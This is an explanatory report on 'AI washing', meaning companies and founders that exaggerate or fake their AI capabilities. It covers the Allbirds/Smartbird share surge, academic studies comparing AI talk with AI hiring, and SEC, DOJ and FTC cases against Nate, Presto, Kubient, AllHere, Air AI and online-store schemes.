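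Retail investors bought $5.2 million of Allbirds shares that Wednesday and sold $950,000 on Thursday, according to data from the research firm Vanda cited by Axios. Their purchases were small next to the $126 million that the company gained in value. William Blair's analysts blamed "a very shallow float, automated momentum and unchecked hype". A shallow float means that few shares are available to trade, so a few buyers can move the price a long way. Vanda had no figures for funds or automated traders, who probably bought too. The shares closed at $10.91 on Thursday, so anyone who had bought at Wednesday's close had lost about a third of their money in a day. Constantin (2026), in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot*, reports that most of the rise had gone within weeks.

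In June the company completed the sale of the shoe business and changed its name again, to Smartbird. It hired Nadia Carlsten, who had run the centre that launched Denmark's first AI supercomputer, as chief executive. Smartbird (2026) announced that its financing facility had doubled to $100 million. The company still had no customers or data centres. Its shares rose more than 50% that morning before falling back.

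Smartbird's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to regulators for the quarter to June, shows that the lenders had provided $8.25 million of the $100 million and that they alone decide whether to provide the rest. The balance sheet shows no property or equipment. Revenue was $2.8 million, all of which went on direct costs, leaving nothing to cover overheads of $10.7 million.

Smartbird itself was the biggest seller of its shares in the available records. It issued about 2.6 million new shares during the quarter and received $15.4 million, or roughly $6 a share. At the old price of $2.50, it would have needed to sell more than six million shares to raise that much, and only 8.8 million existed at the end of March. Smartbird had warned of substantial doubt about its survival, but it later withdrew the warning, partly because of these share sales, according to a filing quoted in Equibles' *BIRD ·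 Smartbird, Inc. · Debt*.

Smartbird's current value is uncertain. Boardroom Alpha, a data service that reproduces Smartbird's *Form 8-K* (2026) from August, lists a market value of $28 million. Insider Monkey's *Smartbird Inc. (BIRD)*, a profile that includes filings from 2 December, lists $12.6 million, but it still describes the company as a maker of running shoes and boat shoes, so its figure may be unreliable. At either value, somebody who bought at the close on 15 April and held on would have lost more than 80%.

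None of this required a false statement. Buyers who had read the April announcement knew that the AI business was still a plan. In its report, Smartbird calls that business "highly speculative, uncertain, unproven" and warns that enthusiasm for AI may not reflect the company's ability to benefit from it.

### What managers say and whom they hire

Companies rarely rename themselves but often talk about AI. This talk is easiest to study in earnings calls, the quarterly conference calls in which executives present results to investors and analysts. Kalyani, Ozkan and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Hype or Reality* that the number of sentences mentioning AI in these calls rose more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

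Boyuan Li's *AI Washing* (2025), a different work from the consumer study with nearly the same title, tests whether companies act on their talk about AI. It covers 721 American listed companies from 2016 to mid-2024. The sample excludes companies that never mentioned AI. It also excludes technology companies, because Li wanted to know whether ordinary businesses invest in AI.

Li measured talk about AI using executives' prepared remarks, which reflect what the company meant to say. For each year, a program that learns which words occur in similar contexts picked out the 100 terms closest to "AI". ChatGPT then answered a list of questions about every passage containing any of these terms, including whether the company was investing in AI and whether it was relying on other firms to develop it. The talk score is the frequency of the terms in passages about building AI in-house, with more weight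 given to terms closer to "AI".

The study measures action, which Li calls "AI walk", by using employees' résumés to calculate the share of a company's jobs whose descriptions involve AI work. An increase of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much companies differ, means about 1.2 more AI jobs per hundred. For talk, it means roughly one or two extra mentions in 2,000 words.

Companies that talk more about AI employ more AI staff, but they are also larger and richer, so it is better to compare each company with itself over time. Before 2019, companies that talked about AI more than usual hired more AI staff over the next two years. From 2019 on, that link disappeared. Companies with one standard deviation more AI staff later filed roughly a quarter more AI patents, while extra talk was associated with slightly fewer.

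Li's share-price results changed somewhat between the full paper of July 2025 and the conference poster of January 2026. Each figure is the abnormal return associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk or AI staff.

| | July 2025 paper | January 2026 poster |
|---|---|---|
| Talk, three days around the call | +0.25% | +0.2% |
| Talk, about a year later | +1.4% if the company had any AI staff over the next year, −1.2% if it had none | −1.9% |
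| AI staff, three days around the call | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| AI staff, about a year later | +25% | +9.3% |

The effect in the first row is quite well supported but very small. A company worth $1 billion gains about $2 million in value from the extra mentions, which is nothing like what happened to Allbirds. Investors in ordinary companies seem to pay slightly more for shares when a company talks about AI, but they don't overreact.

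The figures for the following year are less reliable. In the earlier version, companies that talked about AI and employed AI staff were still gaining from the talk a year later, and only those that talked without such staff lost. In the later version, talk is followed by a loss on average, and the estimated gain from hiring is less than half as large. Both versions suggest a short-lived gain from talk and a lasting one from staff, but the numbers depend heavily on how Li set up the comparison. Even 9.3% is a lot to attribute to one extra AI specialist per hundred jobs, and companies that hire them are probably doing other things well too.

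Classifying companies in hindsight may also exaggerate the penalty for empty talk. Li counts a company as an empty talker if it employs nobody in AI jobs in the four quarters after the call (in the paper) or the two years after it (in the poster). But a company whose sales collapse in that period will cancel its hiring plans, and its shares will fall as well. Li would count it as an empty talker even if its managers had been sincere. The poster counts 246 cases of talk with no AI hiring in the next two years, up to mid-2022, mostly in manufacturing and among smaller companies, and some of those were surely abandoned plans.

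A result about executives' pay makes innocent explanations harder to accept. After ChatGPT appeared, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than those whose chief executives had the least to gain, but the two groups' AI hiring barely differed. This fits Jeremy Stein's theory that managers who care about today's share price will inflate whatever investors are watching.

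Li also finds that AI talk rises sharply in earnings calls held within a week of an offering of new shares, with no matching rise in AI staff. Investors reward the talk about seven times as much at those times, which would make the gain around 1.4%. A company selling $200 million of shares would collect about $3 million extra. This is the clearest sign in Li's work that exaggeration brings in cash, although a company might also talk about AI before an offering because it needs the money to start an AI project and will hire staff later.

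Li identified 98 funds that specialise in AI companies. These funds were more likely to hold companies that had AI staff, but no more likely to hold companies that talked about AI without having such staff. Funds in general distinguished less between the two. Specialists can apparently tell the difference, as the theory of better-informed buyers predicts, yet share prices still rise for three days on talk alone.

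The hiring measure has a serious weakness because it misses AI that a company buys. An insurer could completely change its business by connecting a supplier's strong model to its claims system, without employing anyone whose job description mentions AI. Li tries to deal with this by discarding passages in which the company relies on outsiders, but that depends on managers being clear about who built what and on ChatGPT reading them correctly. The link between talk and hiring weakened just as good models became easy to rent, so some of what looks like growing dishonesty after 2019 could be a change in how companies get their AI.

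### An index for Chinese companies

The Chinese study *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, by Wen Zhanjie and Guo Jingqiao, uses Li's design but different measures. It covers about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding financial and information-technology companies.

Wen and Guo score a company's rhetoric by first counting how often its reports and investor presentations use any of 142 AI terms. They then give the charts and the text beside them to Qwen-VL, a model that can interpret images, which rates exaggeration from 0 to 1. A chart scores near 0 if it shows a specific system design or measured accuracy that matches the text, while a stock picture beside grand claims scores near 1. The final index is the keyword score multiplied by one plus the exaggeration score.

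Qwen-VL's ratings agreed fairly well with those of people who rated 500 of the documents by hand (the rank correlation was 0.81). The formula is a bigger worry. Exaggeration can at most double the keyword score, so the index mostly measures how much a company talks about AI. A company with a keyword score of 4 and entirely honest charts gets an index of 4, while a company with a keyword score of 2 and an exaggeration score of 0.9 gets 3.8. The honest company therefore ranks as the greater washing risk.

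The index of real investment averages three measures in nearly equal parts. The first is the share of a company's new patents that are invention patents, which examiners check more thoroughly than other kinds. The second is spending on software and data that the company records as a lasting asset, relative to revenue. The third is the share of pay that goes to research staff. Little of this is specific to AI. A drug company with good patents and many chemists would score well even if it had never used AI, and a factory that rents excellent AI from a supplier would score badly.

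Wen and Guo flag a company as AI washing in a given quarter if its rhetoric is in the top 30% of its industry and its average investment over the next four quarters is no better than its industry's median. They flag 12.4% of company-quarters, but the rule would flag 15% (30% × 50%) if rhetoric and investment were unrelated. The 12.4% therefore depends mostly on the cut-offs, and stricter ones would have produced a smaller number. It is not evidence that one Chinese company in eight is lying. Because the share is slightly below 15%, companies that talk a lot about AI are, if anything, a little more likely than others to invest.

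Comparisons within companies are more informative. As in Li's study, when a Chinese company talked more than usual about AI, it didn't go on to invest more. Companies that had trouble raising money invested slightly less after the extra talk. The companies that Wen and Guo flagged for AI had also been unusually keen on blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021, without building much of either. Lamont found the same habit in company names, which is probably the best evidence that some firms cater to one fashion after another.

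The study also found that institutions that trade frequently bought more of the companies with strong AI rhetoric, and more still if those companies were flagged. Long-term holders, such as social security funds and large mutual funds, held less of the flagged companies and more of those that invested. Wen and Guo think long-term investors learn the truth by visiting companies. This is plausible, but their reported regressions on investors' holdings don't include a measure of visits.

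Shares rose by about 1.3% in the week around an earnings announcement for each standard deviation of rhetoric. The paper's introduction describes a premium that lasts three to six months, but the tables establish only the one-week gain. Over 180 days the gain disappeared, and for flagged companies the return was about 7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation. Since flagging depends on investment in the following year, Li's problem with hindsight applies here too. If a company ran into trouble, cut its research and lost value, it would be flagged even if it had deceived nobody.

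Wen and Guo also compared whole industries and found that where the average rhetoric score was one point higher, companies filed 12.3% fewer invention patents in the next year and 15.8% fewer two years later. They argue that empty talk draws credit and skilled people away from companies that do research. The comparison uses only 525 industry-years, and one point, the standard deviation among individual companies, is a very large difference between industries. The patents cover every kind of invention, so the result concerns research in general. Rhetoric and weaker research go together, but the result doesn't show which came first, since an industry that is running out of inventions may turn to talk.

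### Investors who could tell the difference

Investors have not always rewarded vague AI talk. *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings* (2025) sorts mentions of AI in American companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018 into actionable, speculative and irrelevant ones. Companies that set out a clear plan gained value, particularly the first time they did so, and later spent more on research and filed more patents. Speculative mentions had no effect on value.

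This agrees with Li's finding that talk predicted hiring before 2019. Investors may have become less careful once AI was fashionable, as the theory of costly checking would predict. Alternatively, investors may be right to treat annual reports and earnings calls differently, because executives take legal risks when they exaggerate in an annual report but have more freedom in the prepared remarks of an earnings call. Li used the same measure of talk in earnings calls before and after 2019, but compared the two periods only for hiring. Comparing share prices as well would help to separate these explanations.

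*Speculation in the Age of AI* also uses earnings calls, but it measures AI washing by comparing a company's rank for AI talk with its rank for actual AI effort. The results suggest that investors overvalue AI-washing companies for about three quarters, whereas Li and Wen and Guo can measure a gain with any confidence for only a few days. Three quarters is long enough for a company to hold three more earnings calls and sell new shares at the higher price.

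## What court and regulatory records show about deceived investors

Allbirds' shares rose sevenfold in a day without anybody making a false statement. According to prosecutors and regulators, some other AI companies lied to the people who funded them. The court papers in those cases include emails, internal messages and the dates on which money arrived, but they mainly give the accusers' side. Most of these companies settle with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. The case against Nate's founder is the first such AI case to head for trial, according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a survey by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC.

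### Nate

Nate was a New York startup whose app let shoppers buy products from retailers' websites with one tap, by choosing the size, entering the customer's card and address, and placing the order. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this. According to the Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, which announced his indictment in April 2025, hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre secretly placed the orders by hand. The alleged victims were the investors, who thought they owned part of a company that could grow without hiring more people.

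According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), filed on the day the indictment became public, Saniger began looking for early investors in the spring of 2019, before Nate had opened its app to the public. He pitched the app as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere". He allegedly told one venture capital fund that neural networks, a kind of software that learns from examples, processed orders in ten seconds on average. The SEC alleges that Nate had no working AI at the time and that contractors typed in the orders, which took much longer.

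An employee of a second fund tested the app by buying something, and the purchase went through. The employee then asked how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger replied, on or about 28 February 2020, that success ranged from 93% to 97% "if you look at the automation piece only" and assume a typical mix of users. For Nate's own target customers, he put it above 99%. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all the orders by hand. Within five weeks of Saniger's reply, each of the two funds had sent Nate $4 million.

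Nate opened the app to everyone in July 2020 and went back to investors in February 2021, claiming that its neural networks "understand HTML and transact on websites in the same way consumers do" (HTML is the code behind web pages). The round closed in June 2021 and brought in about $34 million, including another $5.4 million from the fund that had asked about human involvement, bringing the total raised to about $42 million. On 11 June, an employee confirmed to Saniger in an office chat message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors that month.

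The SEC alleges that Saniger concealed this by telling his automation engineers not to discuss the state of the AI with colleagues. It says he also had engineers complete the test purchases during demonstrations, and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would process those people's orders promptly. The Justice Department alleges that he restricted access to the internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figures were a trade secret.

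In October 2021 a tropical storm hit the Philippines and orders piled up. Saniger had a second call centre set up in Romania, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded*, and had staff process investors' orders first, so the investors probably never noticed the delay. Around the same time Nate's engineers built bots, simple programs that could complete orders on particular websites. Saniger had criticised bots in his first pitch for crashing whenever a shop changed its pages. By the end of 2021 Nate had a partly automated product. If he had described it accurately, it might have looked like an ordinary business slowly replacing its call centre with software.

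*Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged* (Combs, 2025) attributes the collapse of the deception to the storm. The SEC dates the collapse later, to June 2022, when the technology news site The Information published an article questioning Nate's use of AI. The SEC's account seems more likely, because Nate's planned third funding round failed after the article appeared. Nate closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all the money they had put in.

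### Saniger's defence

Saniger has pleaded not guilty to one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each punishable by up to 20 years in prison. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported in December that a $250,000 bond allowed him to live in Spain while he awaits trial. He had waived extradition, according to Quinn Emanuel. As of June 2026, the lawyers had until September to file motions and the judge had scheduled a conference for 5 November. There seems to be no public report of what happened there. The SEC's separate civil case has moved more slowly because the agency had to serve him with papers in Spain.

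His lawyers don't appear to have argued their case in public, but they could draw some arguments from the accusers' own filings. Prosecutors accept that Saniger bought AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. According to the indictment, as quoted by Combs, using AI to automate purchases "was always the goal". The February 2020 reply also contains many conditions, and his lawyers could say that it described how the software performed in tests or how he expected it to perform. Test results or expectations would be a poor answer to a question about "failure rate today", but fraud depends on what he knew or chose to ignore. The clearest evidence of that is the chat message, sent more than a year after the first two funds paid. For the earlier round, the SEC relies on regular updates in which engineers told him that the AI didn't work yet.

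The Nate case only partly supports the idea that hype makes investors check less. The fund that tested the app asked the right question before investing, but it let the seller control the test and supply the answer. If an employee had ordered from a private email address that Nate didn't know, the order would not have received the VIP treatment, and the time of the shop's confirmation email would have shown whether it took ten seconds. A few dozen such orders would have cost almost nothing. The fund could also have refused to invest until it had seen the dashboard. It may have been afraid of losing the deal, as the theory of costly checks predicts, but the complaint doesn't describe the investors' reasoning.

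### Hidden staff and untested software

Presto Automation sold drive-through restaurants a voice-ordering system, Presto Voice, which it said removed the need for staff to take orders. The SEC found that people had to help with the great majority of orders. It also found that until September 2022 every system Presto had installed commercially ran on another company's speech recognition, which Presto hadn't disclosed to investors. Presto settled in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's poor finances and its cooperation. Its finding that Presto made misleading statements didn't establish deliberate fraud, because the main provision it applied doesn't require intent.

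Presto's product took orders, and many restaurants might have been happy with it. Its case is much closer than Nate's to overpromising on a working product, although both companies used off-site workers.

Kubient, an advertising-technology company, sold software called KAI that was supposed to detect fake views of online advertisements. According to Quinn Emanuel, Kubient claimed in the documents for its 2020 share listing that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data. The company also recorded about $1.3 million of revenue for KAI work that it hadn't done, and raised more than $33 million in two share offerings that year. Kubient is the most firmly established fraud among these AI cases because its chief executive, Paul Roberts, pleaded guilty. He received a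 sentence of a year and a day.

Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, misled people who were choosing an adviser. Delphia claimed that its AI used client data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC found that Delphia had never built such a system. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", and the SEC found that claim false too. In March 2024 the firms paid penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 respectively, without admitting or denying the findings. These were small advertising cases, and the SEC did not have to prove that any client lost money.

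Securities cases involved claims about AI before ChatGPT was released. Weil's *Recent SEC and DOJ Enforcement Actions and Charges* includes a case against the chief executive of MoviePass, a cinema subscription company, whom the SEC accused of making false claims about the company's use of AI.

### Invented customers and revenue

Joonko sold recruitment software that was supposed to use AI to find job candidates from under-represented groups. In June 2024 the SEC alleged that its founder, Ilit Raz, had raised at least $21 million after claiming that Joonko had more than 100 customers, including some very large companies. It also alleged that she made up customer testimonials and, when an investor challenged her, produced forged contracts and bank statements. The SEC's enforcement chief at the time called the alleged scheme "old school fraud using new school buzzwords". Prosecutors in New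 York also brought criminal charges.

AllHere made chatbots for schools. Its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, allegedly defrauded investors of nearly $10 million, according to *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors* (Keierleber, 2024). Prosecutors allege that she claimed revenue of $3.7 million for 2020, when the company had taken in about $11,000. She also allegedly named New York City's school system as a customer when it wasn't one, according to The New York Times' *Start-Up Founder Who Sold A.I. Chatbot to Schools Is Charged With Fraud* (2024). *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege* (Fittes, 2024) reports that she is also charged with identity theft, for allegedly sending investors emails in the name of the company's outside financial consultant.

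AllHere did have one very large customer, the Los Angeles school district, which hired it for a $6 million chatbot project. The company filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had by then paid $3 million for completed work, and that Smith-Griffin has pleaded not guilty. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent in connection with the contract. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him as of June, according to Education Week. A real contract with a famous customer presumably made the alleged fabrications easier to believe.

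In a newer case, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a man named Chidambaran in April 2026 over allegedly misleading statements about the finances of a publicly traded company that offered AI-driven business automation. Quinn Emanuel doesn't name the company, but the description fits iLearningEngines, a Maryland firm whose founder and chief executive was Harish Chidambaran. It listed its shares in April 2024, after reporting revenue of about $420 million for the previous year. That August the short seller Hindenburg Research alleged that much of this revenue came from a related company and that iLearningEngines had hidden the connection. The shares lost about half their value in a day, and the firm was in bankruptcy by December. The charges against Chidambaran remain allegations.

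### What happened at Builder.ai

Builder.ai is probably the most famous supposed AI fraud, but the best-known story about it, that its AI assistant "Natasha" was really 700 engineers in India, appears to be false. The London company promised to make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. It raised about $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, and was valued at more than $1 billion. It collapsed in May 2025 after a lender seized most of its cash. Within days, the story about the engineers spread across social media and then into news reports.

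Gergely Orosz, a former software engineer who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, at first repeated the claim that 700 people at Builder.ai were posing as a program that writes apps. He withdrew it after interviewing people who had worked there. Builder.ai did employ hundreds of developers, in India and elsewhere, but customers knew that people were building their apps. A separate team of about 15 engineers was developing a tool that wrote code using other companies' language models. It's also hard to see how the trick could have worked, since 700 people can't write an app in minutes, as such a program would. At Nate, a person only had to fill in an order form while a shopper waited.

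Two other complaints have better support. In 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it had exaggerated its AI and that human engineers did most of the work. That report may be why the 2025 rumour seemed believable. Shortly before the collapse, the company cut its figure for 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million. Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe Innovation, had billed each other for similar amounts, which would have made sales look larger. VerSe denied it. If investors were deceived, the sales figures probably did more harm than the claims about AI.

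### Theranos and Nikola managed without AI

Companies were hiding workers, borrowing technology and inventing sales before the AI boom. Theranos, the blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million by claiming that its own machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The SEC alleged that the machine could do only a few tests and that Theranos ran most samples on modified machines from other manufacturers. This closely resembles Presto's use of another company's speech recognition, but with patients' health at stake. Nikola, which planned to make electric and hydrogen trucks, released a video of a prototype that appeared to be driving along a road but was rolling downhill. Stimwave, which made medical implants, raised about $41 million, nearly the same amount as Nate, for a device with a component that was just a piece of plastic.

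This kind of fraud doesn't require AI, and the records give only limited support to the idea that AI makes it easier. One group of cases, which includes Joonko, AllHere, iLearningEngines and Builder.ai, is mainly about claims concerning customers and money, which companies in any industry can falsify. Excitement about AI may have made those claims more believable, because investors expected AI companies to grow extremely fast, but nobody can tell from the charges whether it did.

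Nate, Presto, Kubient and Delphia made false or misleading claims about their technology, and the fact that the product was AI probably made the deception harder to detect. Anyone who tried to drive Nikola's truck uphill would have seen that it didn't work, and doctors could compare Theranos's results with another laboratory's. But when Nate's contractors ordered the right sneakers, the customer got exactly what working AI would have given her. Only the cost and speed differed, and those were easy to hide while the company was small.

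### Does AI washing pay?

Penalties for AI washing can be tiny compared with the sums raised, and people who say that it pays usually point to this gap. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, paid the SEC $500,000, or 0.07% of what her company raised. But criminal courts have also dealt with several of these cases.

| Company | Raised from investors | What happened to the founder or chief executive |
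|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Over $700 million | $500,000 penalty, then a criminal conviction and a sentence of more than 11 years |
| Nate | Over $42 million (alleged) | Pleaded not guilty |
| Stimwave | About $41 million | Convicted; six years |
| Kubient | Over $33 million | Pleaded guilty; a year and a day |
| Joonko | At least $21 million (alleged) | Charged in June 2024 |
| AllHere | Nearly $10 million (alleged) | Pleaded not guilty |

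The penalty should be compared with what a founder personally gains, which is what matters to the founder, rather than with the amount raised. Most of the money raised goes to the company, which spends it on staff, offices and advertising. Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares and presumably drew a salary for as long as Nate lasted.

If a founder makes $3 million in this way and is caught, a court can order her to repay it and add a penalty of up to the same amount. Financially, she comes out ahead on average if her chance of getting caught is below one half. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that in normal times only about a third of frauds at large American listed companies are detected. They based this on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors who examined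 their books more closely. With a one-in-three chance of getting caught and the maximum penalty, the founder would gain $1 million on average.

That estimate might be too high or too low for startups. A startup that runs out of money leaves angry investors and unpaid staff who have reason to talk. But its accounts are private, nobody can profit by betting against its shares, and a venture fund may prefer to write off a bad investment quietly. The calculation also leaves out prison, which most people would pay a lot to avoid.

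The cases are also an unreliable guide to this question because the table is biased towards frauds that ended badly for the people who committed them. All the startups in it failed or went bankrupt. A founder who faked her automation rate in 2021, then made the claim true in 2024 by buying in a good language model, probably never appears in any court record.

Milder exaggeration seems safer for companies. Boyuan Li's work suggests that it brings in slightly more cash when a company sells shares, and such vague talk is rarely illegal. When companies have to pay, their current shareholders bear the cost, and these may include the people who were deceived. Nikola, for example, agreed to pay $125 million. Its founder, Trevor Milton, was convicted and sentenced to four years in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in March 2025, before a judge had ruled on prosecutors' request that he repay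 shareholders about $680 million.

AI washing therefore seems likely to be profitable on average for people who keep their claims vague, and a bad bet for people who forge documents. For claims like Presto's, which fall in between, the outcome depends mostly on whether a regulator investigates.

### When investors sue

Investors can also sue. In an American securities class action, a few shareholders sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares while the price was allegedly too high. They must show that a statement was false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they lost money when the truth came out. Courts dismiss roughly half of these cases.

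Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks securities class actions, counted seven connected with AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. Investors filed 114 securities class actions during those six months, so about one in ten was connected with AI.

The increase in lawsuits is real, but it's a poor measure of AI washing. Apple's shareholders sued in 2025, alleging that the company had overstated how soon an improved version of its assistant Siri would be ready. The complaint was about overpromising by a company with plenty of working products. Reddit's shareholders also sued, alleging that it had played down how much traffic it was losing to Google's AI-written search answers, but nobody accused it of exaggerating its own AI. The number of suits also depends on share prices, since lawyers have little to claim unless a price has fallen. A general slump in AI shares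 would therefore produce a wave of suits even if companies had become more honest.

Investors rarely bring class actions against startups like Nate. A startup usually has a few professional shareholders, who negotiate with the founder or sue on their own, and often the company has no money left to recover.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The federal government continued to pursue AI washing after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, though it hadn't been obvious that it would. In February, the SEC replaced its crypto and cyber unit with one whose remit explicitly includes AI fraud. The Nate charges followed in April, and Debevoise & Plimpton's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025) took them as a sign that both civil and criminal cases would continue, including cases about private fundraising. In May 2026, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock,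 described his approach as "back to basics", meaning a focus on false accounts and misleading statements to investors.

Law firms have an interest in telling clients that enforcement is a threat, so their view should be discounted somewhat. Quinn Emanuel also notes that the SEC may be scaling back enforcement overall. Prosecutors were still bringing cases in April 2026, as Chidambaran's indictment shows. When prosecutors announced the Nate charges, they argued that such fraud also diverts money from honest startups, but the case itself can't establish that. Schemes that sell "AI" investments or business kits to the public are a separate part of enforcement.

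The number of prosecutions is not a good guide to how much deception there is. Prosecutors choose cases they can win, so they are more likely to charge founders who left a written trail. They also often learn about a fraud from others. A news article about Nate came out before prosecutors acted, as did short sellers' reports on Nikola and iLearningEngines. A startup that gets no press attention could probably deceive investors for years.

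The investors in these cases were also caught up in an earlier, smaller wave of excitement about AI. Nate, Kubient, Joonko and AllHere all raised money on the allegedly false claims before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Nate's largest round closed in 2021, a record year for venture capital. The SEC sued Saniger five years and a week after the second fund wired its $4 million. At that pace, a founder who lied to investors in the autumn of 2026 would not be sued until late 2031.

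## What happened to ordinary buyers and small investors

Somebody who borrows $17,000 to buy an AI sales agent usually can't spread the loss over dozens of other investments, as the venture funds that backed Nate could. In the United States, most of the detailed evidence about such buyers comes from civil cases that the FTC has brought since 2024. The sellers generally settled before trial, so no court has tested most of the agency's allegations.

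### Air AI

Air AI, a company in Phoenix, Arizona, sold "conversational AI" software meant to phone people and talk to them. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI claimed that the software could sound human on calls of 10 to 40 minutes, remember everything, act across more than 5,000 other applications, and "do the entire job of a full time agent". One marketing video compared it with human sales staff, who take holidays, need managers and eventually quit. A business could supposedly hire 100,000 of the software agents "at the tap of a button".

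The product did contain some AI, but the FTC alleges that it often couldn't place calls, book appointments, take down an email address or answer questions accurately. Customers had to write an answer to every question a caller might ask, which makes the product sound more like the relabelled scripts Gartner complained about than an agent. One customer spent months preparing a demonstration for a building company. The software read out parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and invented answers when he hadn't supplied one. He decided he couldn't show it to the builder.

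Air AI sold its conversational AI in two ways. Buyers could pay $15,000 to $30,000 for an "Access Card", which combined the AI with business coaching and other programs. Some never received the AI, and Air AI never delivered an analytics tool it had also promised. Buyers could also pay $25,000 to $100,000 for a licence to resell the AI to other businesses and keep a share of the revenue.

One video claimed that a licence holder would make about $10,000 a year in profit from a "very small" client using ten software callers. At that rate, a buyer who paid $25,000 would recover the money in a year with a total of 25 callers across all clients. A client with 12,000 callers would supposedly bring in $1 million a month. Air AI told buyers that one recent licence holder had made $450,000 in revenue in 30 days, and that in the worst case they could resell the licence for what they had paid. The FTC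 believes that most buyers couldn't resell their licences.

Air AI told hesitant buyers about its refund terms. The Access Card contract promised a full refund if the customer hadn't used Air AI to bring in at least double the price within six months. The licence contract offered to buy the licence back after 120 days, although some customers first had to place a certain number of calls. The FTC alleges that Air AI very rarely paid. In August 2024 one of the owners, Ryan O'Donnell, wrote to several customers that the company was "completely out of cash" and that the owners had given up their apartment, but Air AI kept selling licences.

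Like Spence's signals, a guarantee is informative only if it costs a bad seller more than a good one. A company that won't or can't pay refunds can match an honest rival's guarantee at no cost. Air AI's guarantee probably made things worse, because it led people to stop worrying about whether the product worked. One customer tried to cancel within the 72 hours his contract allowed, but Air AI talked him out of it by pointing to the guarantee.

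The FTC also alleges that Air AI based its prices on what each person could pay. One customer who couldn't afford the Access Card paid a $2,500 deposit and borrowed another $17,000. At 15% interest over five years, he would repay about $24,300 on that loan. Another took out a $15,000 personal loan and a credit card.

Air AI took roughly $19 million. The largest individual losses were $100,000 according to the complaint, but $250,000 according to the FTC's announcement of the case. On 24 March, the FTC filed its *Unopposed Motion to Enter into Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2026), asking an Arizona court to approve a settlement that Air AI and its owners had signed. The settlement bans them from selling business opportunities and sets a judgment of $18 million, nearly all of which the FTC agreed to suspend because they couldn't pay. They owe $50,000, due within 60 days according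 to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission filed stipulated order for injunction against Air AI Technologies* (2026). That is 26 cents for every $100 taken. At Air AI's prices, the $19 million would have come from roughly 190 to 1,300 buyers, so an equal split would give each between $40 and $260.

### Online stores and Operation AI Comply

In September 2024 the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five cases meant to show that there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". Three were against companies that sold online stores. In the typical scheme, a customer pays the company to open and run a shop in the customer's name on Amazon or a similar site, then pays again for stock. The company says its AI will choose products and prices while the customer collects "passive income". The FTC sued a fourth company of this kind, Click Profit, in March 2025.

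| Company | Promise | Price | Alleged losses | Agreed judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend Ecom | Monthly income of five figures by the second year | Tens of thousands of dollars, and tens of thousands more for stock | At least $25 million | $25 million, partly suspended |
| FBA Machine | A "risk-free" business with seven-figure sales | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Over $15 million | $15.7 million, partly suspended |
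| Click Profit | Six to eight figures of income, using a proprietary AI system | At least $45,000, and thousands more for stock | At least $14 million | $13.6 million and $7.3 million against two groups of defendants, partly suspended |

The remaining company in the 2024 group, Ecommerce Empire Builders, charged almost $2,000 for training or up to $35,000 for a finished store.

According to the FTC, Amazon had blocked, suspended or terminated about 95% of Click Profit customers' stores. The agency's figures also show that, after Amazon's fees, more than a fifth of the stores earned nothing and another third had lifetime sales below $2,500. Even if those sales had been pure profit, they would have covered less than 6% of Click Profit's minimum fee. PPC Land's *FTC settles with e-commerce scheme operators in massive fraud case* reports 230 stores, which works out to an average loss of about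 $61,000 per store.

Click Profit told customers it had spent $5 million on a supercomputer to find the most profitable products. Entrepreneur's *‘Passive Income’ Amazon AI ‘Scheme’ Allegedly Scammed Customers* quotes the FTC's allegation that the AI technology did not exist. The Ascend and FBA Machine cases are mainly about income, and it's less clear how much software either company had. A buyer could have asked why a company that could reliably pick winning products needed to sell its method. Such a company might have had a legitimate reason, since franchises also expand with other people's money, but a good franchise can show a newcomer the accounts of its existing branches.

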